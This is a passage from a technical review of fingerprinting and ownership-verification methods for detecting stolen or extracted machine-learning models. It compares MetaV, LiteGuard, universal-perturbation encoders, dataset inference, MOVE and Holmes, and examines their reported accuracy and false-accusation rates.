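| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 0.676 | 0.936 | 0.603 | 0.786 |
| Predicting a protein property (CASP) | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.520 | 0.534 |
| Generating housing data | 0.783 | 0.977 | 0.798 | 0.991 |
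| Predicting molecular properties (QM9) | 0.598 | 0.803 | 0.550 | 0.645 |
| Generating weather sequences | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.991 |

LiteGuard did better in every row, but on CASP neither method distinguished distilled copies from independent models much better than chance. This failure is not apparent from the overall figure of 0.902 because only 15 of the 91 stolen models were distilled.

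One likely reason is that the detectors were not trained on any distilled models. A fine-tuned copy starts from the protected model's weights, as the checkpoints do in a sense. A distilled copy has new weights and learns to imitate the protected model only on the inputs that the thief chose. An optimised query can be very different from those inputs, so the copy may answer it differently from the protected model. This fits the results on CIFAR-100, where LiteGuard's AUC was 0.996 for fine-tuned copies and 0.786 for distilled ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because LiteGuard reached 0.991 on distilled copies in the housing and weather tasks with the same kind of training set.

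The comparison puts MetaV at a disadvantage. In the CIFAR-100 test, it had one model on each side and no checkpoints, so it had to fit 1.3 million values to two networks, which Pan and colleagues did not design it to do. MetaV improved considerably with more models. On QM9, its AUC was 0.849 with ten trained models per set, about the same as LiteGuard's 0.858 with two. LiteGuard reached 0.944 with five models per set, still slightly below MetaV with 30. On CASP, LiteGuard with five models matched MetaV with 30. LiteGuard's main advantage is thus that it needs fewer trained models. Yang and colleagues did not test it with more than five, so their results do not show which method is better for an owner who has many trained models.

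Two further experiments help to explain the difference. In one, they exchanged the verifiers of the two methods on CIFAR-100:

| | One verifier for all queries | One verifier per query |
|---|---|---|
| MetaV's training | 0.676 | 0.793 |
| LiteGuard's training, with checkpoints | 0.809 | 0.936 |

Each change improved the AUC by 0.12 to 0.14, with or without the other. In the other experiment, groups of queries shared a verifier. The AUC fell from 0.936 with separate verifiers to 0.906 with groups of ten and 0.853 with groups of 50. A shared verifier can use combinations of answers that an average ignores, but with so few reference models it evidently learned more accidental combinations than useful ones. That might change with 30 models per set.

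The shortage of reference models in the CIFAR-100 comparison did not affect all the other methods equally. IPGuard, with an AUC of 0.708, and ADV-TRA, with 0.845 overall, build their queries from the protected model alone, so the shortage cannot affect them. ADV-TRA uses sequences of adversarial examples that cross the decision boundary, and it did better than LiteGuard on distilled copies, with 0.816 against 0.786. The universal-perturbation method of Peng and colleagues scored 0.752, but it includes an encoder trained with a contrastive loss on reference models. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they trained that encoder or how many models they used, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method works with enough reference models.

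These AUCs do not measure the rate of false accusations or show which independent models scored highest. On CIFAR-100, the protected model was a ResNet-18, the independent reference model was a DenseNet-169, and the test included independent models of both kinds. Separate scores for the independent ResNet-18s would have shown whether LiteGuard had partly learned to recognise the architecture. The housing task gives some evidence that LiteGuard can work without doing so, because both reference models there had the same architecture and the AUC was 0.977.

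### Graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of linked items (nodes) such as the atoms of a molecule or the members of a social network. *GNNFingers* (2024) applies the joint scheme to such models, using specially constructed graphs as queries and a trained verification module to judge the answers. It reports 100% true positives and 100% true negatives on 200 suspect models, both for classifying whole graphs and for classifying single nodes.

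In Yang and colleagues' test on QM9, with one trained model on each side, GNNFingers had a mean AUC of 0.608 over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.403 to 0.813. LiteGuard had a higher mean AUC, with an interval of 0.799 to 0.807. This lies entirely within GNNFingers' interval, although Yang and colleagues write that LiteGuard's intervals never overlap with those of the other methods. The width of GNNFingers' interval suggests that the outcome depends heavily on chance when there is only one independent reference model.

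In *Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) also trained a classifier on independent models and extracted copies that the owner makes. They first tested an older detector that judged one node at a time from a model's internal representations. When they gave it only output probabilities, it did no better than guessing in most cases. Their own classifier uses the model's outputs as a whole and was nearly perfect in all 16 settings they tested.

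Part of that success comes from the owner hiding some of the features in the training data before training the protected model. This alters the model's behaviour in a way that only extracted copies inherit, but it also reduced accuracy by up to 5%. Because the method alters the protected model, it is a hybrid of fingerprint and watermark, and an owner whose model is already on the market would have to retrain it to benefit.

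### Reference models without a trained verifier

An owner can also use reference models without fitting a verifier to them. In *IrisFP*, each fingerprint is a small group of adversarial images, and the owner measures how often each reference model returns the expected labels for the group. The owner then keeps the groups that best separate stolen from independent models, as ranked by *Cohen's d*. This is the difference between the average matching rates of the stolen and independent sets, divided by a pooled measure of how much the rates vary within each set.

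Each group also gets its own threshold. If μ is the average matching rate and σ the standard deviation, with subscripts S for stolen and I for independent models, the threshold is

θ = (μ_S/σ_S + μ_I/σ_I) / (1/σ_S + 1/σ_I).

For example, stolen models might match on 80% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and independent models on 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The threshold is then 60%, which is two standard deviations from each average. It is above the midpoint of 50% because the independent models vary more. This placement gives missed thefts and false accusations equal weight, so an owner who considers a false accusation worse would have to set the threshold higher.

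The method classifies a suspect as stolen if it reaches the threshold on enough of the groups. It estimates only two averages and two standard deviations for each group, instead of thousands of weights, and does not use the reference models to shape the images. It can still overfit, though less severely, because with few reference models the averages are uncertain and some of the groups that best separate those models will do so by luck.

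## Encoders trained with a supervised contrastive loss

Unlike a verifier, an encoder lets the owner compare the suspect model directly with the protected one, by the angle between their vectors. To detect model extraction, Peng and colleagues combined an unusual kind of adversarial query with an encoder whose training objective uses both stolen and independent reference models.

### One perturbation for many images

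Ordinary adversarial examples require a separate calculation for each image. Peng and colleagues instead add the same pattern, a *universal adversarial perturbation* v, to all their images. The size of v must not exceed a chosen limit ξ, and the model must label x and x + v differently with a probability of at least 1 − δ for a randomly drawn image x. Setting δ to 0.2 allows v to fail on up to one image in five.

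Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for six networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm calculates the smallest extra change that would change the label and adds it to the pattern. If the pattern then exceeds the size limit ξ, the algorithm shrinks it back to that limit. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used, although they altered no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Processing the images in a different order produces a different pattern, so one network has many universal perturbations.

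A single small pattern can work on so many images because the decision boundary has a similar orientation near different images. The same team calculated the shortest route across the boundary for many images and found that most routes lay close to a small set of shared directions. For one network, random noise changed 10% of the labels, a random mixture of the 100 main shared directions changed 38%, and a universal perturbation changed 85%, with all three the same size. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that these perturbations also follow directions in which the boundary is strongly curved, although the algorithm that generates them does not search for curvature.

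The universal-perturbation method is slow to prepare. In a 2026 comparison of fingerprinting methods by Yang and colleagues, preparing it for one ResNet-18 took almost five hours, compared with about a minute for IPGuard.

### What an extracted copy inherits

An extracted copy is trained to reproduce the protected model's outputs on many images, so its decision boundary should have roughly the same shape, though the details can differ a lot. Peng and colleagues found points on the protected model's boundary, where its two most likely labels tie, and tested extracted copies on them. The copies usually gave one label a clearly higher score than the others, so the points were well inside one of the copies' decision regions. This helps explain why IPGuard, which relies on individual points near the boundary, has trouble identifying extracted copies.

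The shared directions survive extraction better. Peng and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each model they calculated as many universal perturbations as an image has pixels. They then found the main directions u₁, u₂, … of the protected model's perturbations and compared how strongly each suspect model's perturbations followed them. If the suspect's perturbations are vᵢ and the protected model's are wⱼ, the inconsistency is

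Σₘ ( Σᵢ (vᵢ · uₘ)² − Σⱼ (wⱼ · uₘ)² )².

The inconsistency is zero when both sets follow every direction equally strongly. Extracted copies had about a third of the inconsistency of independent models.

An owner cannot use this measure on a real suspect, because calculating a model's perturbations requires its weights. The owner can instead add the protected model's perturbation to some images and check how the suspect's outputs change. If the suspect is a copy, its confidence in the labels it gave the unaltered images should fall sharply.

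Universal perturbations can transfer between separately trained models, which weakens Peng and colleagues' argument that such models have independent sets of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's perturbation on the five others, which had different architectures, and it still changed 39% to 74% of the labels. The perturbation they calculated for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of VGG-19's own labels and 73.5% of those of VGG-16, a closely related network. A high rate of changed labels is therefore poor evidence of copying by itself, especially between related architectures. Copies and independent models may still respond differently, but the detector has to find that difference in the finer detail of the models' outputs.

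### The fingerprint and its views

Peng and colleagues record the suspect's soft predictions for *n* images, each with and without the perturbation:

[f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)].

Here f(x) is the soft prediction for image x. With 100 images and ten classes, the fingerprint takes 200 queries and contains 2,000 numbers.

The owner uses the K-means clustering algorithm to sort the protected model's training images into *n* groups, so that images in the same group produce similar values in the model's last layer. The owner then takes one image from each group, because a random choice might include many images near the same part of the boundary. In the tests, adding images widened the average gap between stolen and independent models, but only up to about 70 images.

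Training an encoder requires many fingerprints, but the owner has only a few models. Peng and colleagues therefore make several *views* of each fingerprint. They find each selected image's nearest neighbours in the protected model's output and build further fingerprints from those neighbours. All the views of a model use different images but the same perturbation, and they cover similar parts of the boundary. They checked that views of one fingerprint resembled each other more than they resembled other fingerprints with the same label.

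With 200 views each, the protected model and ten reference models supply 2,200 fingerprints. These give the encoder plenty of variation between images, but the variation between honest developers comes from only five independent models. Adding views or checkpoints does not increase the variation between developers.

Verification also takes many queries. Peng and colleagues recommend 20 fingerprints for a claim, which means 4,000 queries to the suspect model, whereas MetaV uses 100 queries.

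### Deriving the loss

The encoder maps fingerprint *i* to a vector zᵢ and rescales it to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Training should make the cosine high for two fingerprints with the same label and low for two with different labels. The protected model and its copies have label 0, and independent models have label 1.

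Take one fingerprint *i*, the *anchor*, and another, *p*, with the same label. Imagine drawing one fingerprint at random from the rest of the batch, with closer ones more likely to come up. If the chance of drawing a fingerprint *a* is proportional to exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ), the probability of drawing *p* is

q(i, p) = exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ),

where the sum runs over every fingerprint in the batch except *i*. The quantity −log q(i, p) is small when *p* is much closer to the anchor than the others are.

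Contrastive learning without labels minimises this quantity, using another view of the same item as *p* and treating everything else as different. For a detector, that would mean pushing the protected model away from its own copies. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by treating every item with the anchor's label as a match. The loss for anchor *i* is the average over all the matches,

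Lᵢ = −(1/|Ψ(i)|) Σₚ log q(i, p),

and the total loss is the sum of Lᵢ over all the fingerprints in the batch. Ψ(i) is the set of other fingerprints with the same label as *i*, |Ψ(i)| is their number, and *p* runs over that set. The *temperature* τ is a positive number that sets how much more the closest fingerprints count than distant ones. (It is a setting of the encoder's training and has nothing to do with the temperature of the suspect model's probabilities.)

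The order of averaging and taking logarithms affects the loss. Suppose an anchor has two matches, with q = 0.90 and q = 0.01. Averaging the logarithms, as above, gives a loss of 2.36. Averaging first would give only 0.79, and training would do less to bring the distant match closer. That match might be an extracted copy of the owner's model that differs from the other copies. On ImageNet photographs, Khosla and colleagues obtained 78.7% accuracy with the average outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside.

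### A worked example

Suppose the batch contains one fingerprint from each of four models, the encoder's vectors have two dimensions, and the temperature is 0.5. The weight in the table is exp(cosine / 0.5).

| Model and vector | Cosine with protected | Weight | Cosine with stolen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected (1, 0) | – | – | 0.8 | 4.953 |
| Stolen (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 4.953 | – | – |
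| Independent X (0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.6 | 3.320 |
| Independent Y (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.301 | 0 | 1.000 |

With the protected model as the anchor, the stolen model is the only match. Its weight is 4.953 and the weights add up to 6.254, so the loss is −log(4.953 / 6.254) = 0.233. With the stolen model as the anchor, the protected model is the only match. Its weight is also 4.953, but the weights add up to 9.273, so the loss is 0.627.

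Model X causes most of the difference. It is at right angles to the protected model but fairly close to the stolen one, and its weight rises from 1.000 to 3.320. Model Y's weight rises by only 0.699. Without X in the batch, the two losses would be 0.059 and 0.184.

Training responds mainly to X. Khosla and colleagues show from the slope of the loss that each fingerprint with a different label pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share of the total weight. For the stolen model, this share is 0.358 for X and 0.108 for Y, so X pushes 3.3 times as hard. At a temperature of 0.1, which Khosla and colleagues used in their experiments, the ratio would be about 400. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the independent models that most resemble copies.

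The loss pushes independent models away from the copies most strongly when they lie close together, which helps avoid false accusations if the labels are right. If a public model that the owner assumed to be independent was distilled from the protected model, it would probably lie close to the copies, and training would push it away from them especially strongly.

### Why independent models need labels

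An alternative is to train the encoder without labels as part of an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. The compressed version has to keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in the fingerprints, such as which images are difficult or how confident a model generally is. An honest model trained on similar data will resemble the protected model in many of these respects. If copying affects only a small part of the 2,000 numbers in a fingerprint, the autoencoder can discard that part and still reconstruct the fingerprint well. Its loss doesn't penalize placing an honest model as close to the protected model as a copy, whereas the supervised loss rises whenever an independent model is close to the protected model or its copies.

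A drawback of Peng and colleagues' labelling is that all the independent models share one label, so training also pulls them towards each other, although the only thing they necessarily have in common is that they are not copies. In the tests, the fingerprints of stolen models were tightly grouped and those of independent models were much more spread out. The encoder was trained on only five independent models, and it may place the fingerprint of a new one away from theirs. On CIFAR-10, independent ResNet34s had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 to the protected model, while independent GoogLeNets averaged 0.30. Peng and colleagues note that the encoder worked best on architectures it had been trained on, such as ResNet34.

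### The tests on three datasets

For each dataset, Peng and colleagues trained a protected model on half of the training images. They made extracted copies and independent models with four other architectures, ten of each kind per architecture. For Fashion-MNIST, they made ten of each kind for every combination of architecture and training algorithm. They trained the encoder on five extracted copies and five independent models and tested it on the rest. By these numbers, the test sets held 115 extracted copies and 115 independent models for Fashion-MNIST, and 35 of each for the other two datasets. TinyImageNet, the hardest of the three, has 200 classes.

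The similarities in the table are averages for each architecture, or for each combination on Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Similarity of stolen models | Similarity of independent models | AUC | IPGuard's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

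The gap was smallest on TinyImageNet, probably because the theft was less successful. The protected model classified 48% of the test images correctly, while the extracted copies classified 35% to 44% correctly, depending on their architecture. A copy that imitates the original poorly has less in common with it. In a separate test, however, copies that recovered only 78% of the original's performance still had an average similarity of 0.88.

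These are good results against extraction, which defeated IPGuard. But the encoder's AUC of 1.0 doesn't cover independent models with the protected model's architecture, because none were tested. On CIFAR-10, for example, the protected model was the only ResNet18. The transfer between VGG-19 and VGG-16 suggests that an independent model with the same architecture might react strongly to the perturbation.

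A single fingerprint can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the independent fingerprints had a similarity above 0.4. Peng and colleagues average over many fingerprints, which reduces the effect of images that happen to produce a high similarity. Averaging does not help if an independent model resembles the protected one on most images.

Most changes to the stolen copies made little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the copies' similarity stayed above 0.88 after fine-tuning, after pruning of 20% to 60%, and after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to label adversarial examples correctly, had a larger effect. The similarity began to fall after about 120 rounds, and after 270 rounds the gap between copies and independent models had almost disappeared, but by then the copy had lost 17 percentage points of accuracy.

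A thief could also train the copy on images with universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one of their networks this way to make it more robust. After five extra epochs, a new perturbation calculated from the retrained network's weights still changed 76% of the labels, compared with 94% before. But the owner of a stolen model has only the old perturbation, and the experiment does not show how well that would still work.

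### Shared training data and a second protected model

Two honest developers may train on many of the same images, such as those in a public collection. Peng and colleagues tested whether this leads to false accusations. They trained 20 independent models on Fashion-MNIST, each of which shared between 0% and 90% of its training data with the protected model. The average similarities stayed between about 0.04 and 0.11, with no sign that a large overlap would make an honest model look stolen.

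The result supports the claim that the encoder detects copying and does not just react to shared data. But the test used Fashion-MNIST, the dataset on which stolen and independent models were already furthest apart. Even a modest effect of shared data would matter more on TinyImageNet, where independent models already averaged 0.24 to 0.29 and some copies were not far above 0.7. The twenty models were also spread over the range of overlap, so there were only a few at each level. As far as Peng and colleagues describe it, the test varied the data but did not combine a large overlap with the protected model's own architecture.

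Another experiment tested whether an owner could reuse an encoder for a second protected model. This model was independent of the first and had its own set of ten stolen and ten independent models, as well as a new perturbation. The encoder trained for the first model gave the second model's stolen models an average similarity of 0.85 and its independent models an average of 0.33.

This is a little surprising because the second protected model, its copies and its independent models were not copied from the first model. An encoder that had learned only to recognise the first model should have grouped them all together. It evidently learned something more general, perhaps how a model's probabilities change when the owner adds a perturbation calculated for that model. If so, an independent model that happens to be sensitive to the perturbation could be mistaken for a copy.

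The loss of separation is fairly large, although Peng and colleagues describe it as slight. The gap between the averages was 0.52 for the transferred encoder, compared with 0.77 to 0.99 on the same dataset for an encoder used with the protected model it was trained for. They report no AUC or error rates for the transferred encoder. An owner who reuses an encoder would at least have to set a new threshold, which would require models trained independently of the second protected model.

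### How much the loss contributes

The detector's success could come from the queries, the labels or the contrastive form of the loss, but the evidence is strongest for the queries. Peng and colleagues replaced the universal perturbation with ordinary adversarial examples of about the same size, kept the encoder's design and the other settings unchanged, and found that the scores of stolen and independent models moved closer together. They also plotted the fingerprints before encoding. Fingerprints made with the universal perturbation already formed separate groups for the protected model, its copies and the independent models, while those made with ordinary adversarial examples were mixed together.

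To assess the contrastive loss, Peng and colleagues compared a plot of fingerprints encoded by the contrastive encoder with one from an autoencoder. With the contrastive encoder, the protected model's points were mixed with those of its copies, and the independent models' points were on the other side of the plot. With the autoencoder, all three groups were separate. The researchers conclude that contrastive learning is vital to their method's nearly perfect detection rate.

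The plots only weakly support this. The autoencoder lacked both the labels and the contrastive form, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference. Both plots also use t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two. It shows well which points are neighbours but often distorts the distances between groups, and the detector depends on those distances. An AUC for the autoencoder would have been more informative, particularly since the autoencoder did keep the independent models apart from the copies.

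Khosla and colleagues made a more useful comparison for ordinary image classification. They trained networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture in three ways and measured the share of test images that each classified correctly:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, without labels | 93.6% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| Cross-entropy, with labels | 95.0% | 75.3% | 78.2% |
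| Contrastive, with labels | 96.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% |

In Khosla and colleagues' experiments, adding labels to contrastive training improved accuracy by 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with the contrastive loss, with labels in both cases, improved it by 0.5 to 1.2 points. If the same held for fingerprints, most of the encoder's advantage over an autoencoder would come from the labelled independent models. But the effects may differ considerably in size, because Khosla and colleagues had at least tens of thousands of labelled images and the fingerprint encoder had ten reference models.

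MetaV and LiteGuard, which use cross-entropy, do not show whether the contrastive loss helps either, because they also use different queries. The same problem affects the retest in which the universal-perturbation method reached an AUC of 0.752, between MetaV and LiteGuard. A direct test would give the fingerprints of the same ten reference models to a cross-entropy classifier and a contrastive encoder, then compare their errors on new independent models. Even if the errors were equal, the encoder might have an advantage because it compares two fingerprints, so an owner can try it on a second protected model, as Peng and colleagues did. A classifier that scores one fingerprint at a time cannot compare a suspect model's answers with those of the second protected model.

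### Retests by other teams

In *DeepCore*, Sun, Zhang and Li (2024) tested the method on 21 independent models, including the case missing from the original experiments. Ten had the protected model's architecture, and the overlap in training data ranged from none to complete. The method falsely flagged 5% of the independent models on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and missed 4% and 6% of the 80 stolen models, respectively. Five per cent of 21 is a single model, so the true false-accusation rate could be much lower or several times higher. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the original AUC of 1.0 as a guarantee against false accusations.

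Sun and colleagues' own method uses no trained encoder. It creates one image per class that the protected model classifies with extremely high confidence, then compares the suspect's outputs using a fixed distance measure. One version made no errors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it missed 3% of the stolen models and falsely flagged 4% of the independent ones. So few independent models were tested that the difference from the encoder's results on CIFAR-10 again amounts to about one model. Sun and colleagues also chose their thresholds after studying the distribution of distances for existing models. Still, the comparison suggests that a learned encoder may be unnecessary when the queries are good enough.

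Yang and colleagues got considerably worse results. On 120 stolen and 120 independent models, they measured an AUC of 0.850 for CIFAR-10 and 0.806 for CIFAR-100. For distilled copies on CIFAR-10, the AUC was only 0.679, and at their reported threshold the method caught 73% of the copies and falsely flagged 30% of the independent models. Distillation is similar to the extraction attack on which Peng and colleagues had reported an AUC of 1.0. However, Yang and colleagues describe the method as using universal perturbations as fingerprints, and they define the AUC in terms of matching rates, so they may have counted matching labels instead of training an encoder on probabilities. If so, their low figures would apply only to the queries, not to the complete detector.

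## Classifiers that judge one example at a time

A verifier such as MetaV's takes a suspect model's answers to all the queries as a single input, so each reference model provides only one training item. Some detectors instead apply a trained classifier to one example at a time, such as a single photograph, and combine the scores to decide whether the model is stolen. A handful of models can then provide thousands of training items.

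Pooling scores across examples, like averaging over fingerprints in Peng and colleagues' method, evens out random errors but cannot correct for a general resemblance between an independent model and the protected one. That resemblance makes most examples score a little too high, so adding more of them makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the owner's private training data, which an innocent developer should not have. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so they usually lie further from it than new examples do. A copy inherits some of this pattern, even if the thief never saw the data. The owner therefore checks whether the private examples lie further from the suspect model's boundary than public examples do.

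A procedure called Blind Walk estimates the distance from hard labels alone. It moves an image in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect model labels it differently, and records how far the image moved. It does this in 30 random directions, giving 30 distances per image. Testing 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries. A second procedure uses the suspect model's weights to calculate the shortest route to each class, but Maini and colleagues found that the random walks generally worked better.

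The owner then trains a small network, the *regressor*, to tell private images from public ones by their distances. All its training distances come from the protected model, so it never learns from an independent one. To test a suspect, the owner scores equal numbers of private and public images and compares the average scores. A statistical test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. The owner makes an accusation if the p-value is below a chosen limit and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive.

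Dataset inference uses a broader definition of "stolen" than most fingerprinting papers. It is meant to flag a model trained from scratch on the owner's private data, even if its developer never used the protected model. By contrast, Peng and colleagues counted models that shared training data with the protected one as independent.

### Many weak scores

Maini and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why pooling helps. Each input contains a part that indicates its label, +1 or −1, and D numbers of pure noise with variance σ². Training adds each example's noise, multiplied by its label, to the model's weights. When the model later classifies a training example, the example's noise matches what it contributed to the weights. This raises the example's expected *margin*, the strength of the model's output in favour of the correct label, by Dσ². A new example's noise is unrelated to the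 weights, so it adds zero to the margin on average.

The other examples' contributions make any single margin very variable. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best guess about whether one example was in the training set is correct with a probability of

Φ(√(D / 2m)),

while a comparison of the averages over all m private examples and m public ones is correct with a probability of

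Φ(√D / (2√2)).

For D = 900 and m = 50,000, the first is barely better than a coin flip, and the second is about 10⁻²⁶ short of certainty.

The experiments used far fewer examples. Using Blind Walk and ten private CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy and about 10⁻⁴ for copies trained on the protected model's answers. On CIFAR-100, the p-value for copies trained on the model's answers was about 0.1, so the owner would need more images. The experiments tested only one independent model per dataset, with p-values of 0.68 and 1.

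### Honest models trained on similar data

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in that control. The independent model had been trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. Those images would tend to lie far from that model's decision boundary, so the private images would look close by comparison and the model would appear not to be stolen.

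For a fairer test, they randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained the protected model on one half and an independent model on the other. They used the separate CIFAR-10 test images as the public set, so the independent model had seen neither the private nor the public images. They did the same with CIFAR-100 and averaged over five runs, using ten private images each time. The gap in the table is the difference between the average scores of private and public images, and a large positive gap suggests theft.

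| Model tested | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Original control, trained on the public images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, dataset inference would confidently flag an honest developer's model as stolen, even though its training set shared no images with the owner's. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker, and whether it led to an accusation would depend on the chosen limit. When Szyller and colleagues used more private images, up to 100, the evidence against the independent model became stronger.

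The two models in that experiment had the same architecture, but false accusations do not seem to require this. In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet on one half of CIFAR-10 and a VGG, a different architecture, on the other half. Dataset inference judged each to be stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Adding noise to the VGG's training images only raised its p-value to 10⁻⁴.

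Developers may well have data this similar in practice. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic financial data from the same vendor, which generates a separate dataset for each client from one distribution.

### What causes the false accusations?

Szyller and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. The first returns to the linear classifier. If the owner reveals only k private examples and accuses when the difference in margins exceeds half its expected value for a stolen model, the probability of accusing an independent model is

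1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

If k equals m, this gives the tiny error that Maini's team calculated. But with ten examples instead of 50,000, and D still at 900, the error is 44%. Szyller's team also argue that D cannot be very large, because the noise would overwhelm the classifier. In their version of the problem, where the informative part of the input is weak, accuracy is at most 62% for D = 1,000. With D = 10, an owner who reveals 10,000 of the 50,000 private examples still has a 31% chance of making a false accusation.

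This formula shows that the original guarantee does not cover a test with ten examples. But the formula does not explain the experiment's result, because it predicts fewer false accusations as the owner reveals more examples, whereas the independent model looked more likely to be stolen.

The second explanation covers neural networks. Under certain conditions, two networks with the same structure, trained on separate data from the same distribution, have expected margins that differ by at most ε with probability at least one half. Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference cannot tell such networks apart. But if ε is small, the protected model should also treat its own training images much like new ones, so the test would have little to detect in either model. The experiment, however, found a large gap in both.

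The independent model was trained on neither the private nor the public images. If both sets are random draws from one distribution, it should treat them alike on average, however closely it resembles the protected model. Yet a difference persisted over five random splits, which suggests that something else separated the two sets, perhaps a systematic difference between the CIFAR-10 training and test images or in how the software processed them. Szyller and colleagues tried adding images from the independent model's half to the regressor's public examples, and separately tried a larger regressor, but the false accusations remained and the experiments did not firmly establish their cause.

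An owner's private and public data may differ much more than two parts of CIFAR-10 do. For instance, if a hospital's private scans are sharper than the public ones, any competent model might place them further from its decision boundary. Because the regressor has learned from only one model, it could wrongly treat this greater distance as evidence that a model was trained on the private scans.

Requiring a larger gap would not solve the problem. In another experiment by Szyller and colleagues, a thief trained a model on the owner's entire dataset but used adversarial training. The gap fell to 0.12 on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the honest model's 1.14, so the test missed the theft. Accuracy also dropped, from 92% to 86%. The two experiments used training sets of different sizes, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a stolen model can have a much smaller gap than an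 honest one.

### Teaching the model an unusual feature

Li and colleagues blame the false accusations on features that any model of the task would learn. For example, any classifier of animals and vehicles has to learn something about fur and wheels. To avoid this problem, they give the protected model a feature that other developers' models are unlikely to have.

Before training, the owner selects 10% of the images and redraws them in a different style, such as that of an oil painting. The labels stay the same, so a painted cat is still labeled "cat". The owner trains the protected model on the mixed set and a second model on the original images alone. A classifier then learns to distinguish the two models by how they respond to painted images.

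If the owner can inspect the suspect's weights, the classifier's input is the *gradient* of the loss, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to reduce the model's error on an image. The method keeps only the sign of each number, so (0.02, −1.3, 0.4) becomes (+1, −1, +1). Signs worked better than full gradients, perhaps because a few large values no longer dominate. An earlier conference version of the method required access to the weights.

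MOVE adds a version for suspect models that return probabilities. It subtracts the probabilities for the original image from those for the painted one. A single difference did not provide enough information to train a good classifier, so the method takes five, using the painted image as it is, flipped, and shifted in three ways. With ten classes, this gives the classifier 50 numbers per image. Li and colleagues consider verification from labels alone impossible because the method is designed to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

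Like the graph method of Zhou and colleagues, MOVE falls between a fingerprint and a watermark because it requires the owner to alter the training data. Unlike many watermarks, it does not train the model to give wrong answers to secret inputs. The model's accuracy stayed at about 92% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 82.4% to 80.4% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

MOVE cleared the independent model in every reported test, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00, and detected all six kinds of stolen model. In the same comparison, dataset inference wrongly flagged the independent model on both datasets, with and without access to the weights. But MOVE was again tested on only one independent model per dataset, which Li and colleagues describe only as not stolen. They used the split of CIFAR-10 to show a flaw in dataset inference, but did not report how MOVE performs on it. They also did not test a model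 whose honest developer had added stylised images to the training data to make it more robust. Such a model might respond to stylised images much as the protected one does.

### Subtracting what models have in common

MOVE can fail when developers fine-tune a large public model on their own data, as many now do. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with some of the images painted. The model classified only 18% of the painted images correctly, compared with 88% for a network trained from scratch. Because it had barely learned the special feature, MOVE could not identify even an exact copy of it (p = 0.55). Dataset inference had the opposite problem and again wrongly flagged models fine-tuned on separate halves of CIFAR-10 as stolen, with p-values of 10⁻²¹ or less.

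Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the protected model alone and try to remove the common features from the comparison. Their detector, Holmes, uses two *shadow models*, which the owner trains for reference:

- The poisoned shadow model starts as a copy of the protected model. The owner takes the 10% of training images that the protected model has learned best, adds a small pattern to them, gives them all the same label, and continues training on these and the remaining images. This is meant to disrupt what the model remembers about the selected images while preserving its general ability.
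- The benign shadow model starts from the same public model as the protected one. The owner fine-tunes it on the private data without the half that the protected model has learned best. It should be good at the task but lack many of the protected model's peculiarities.

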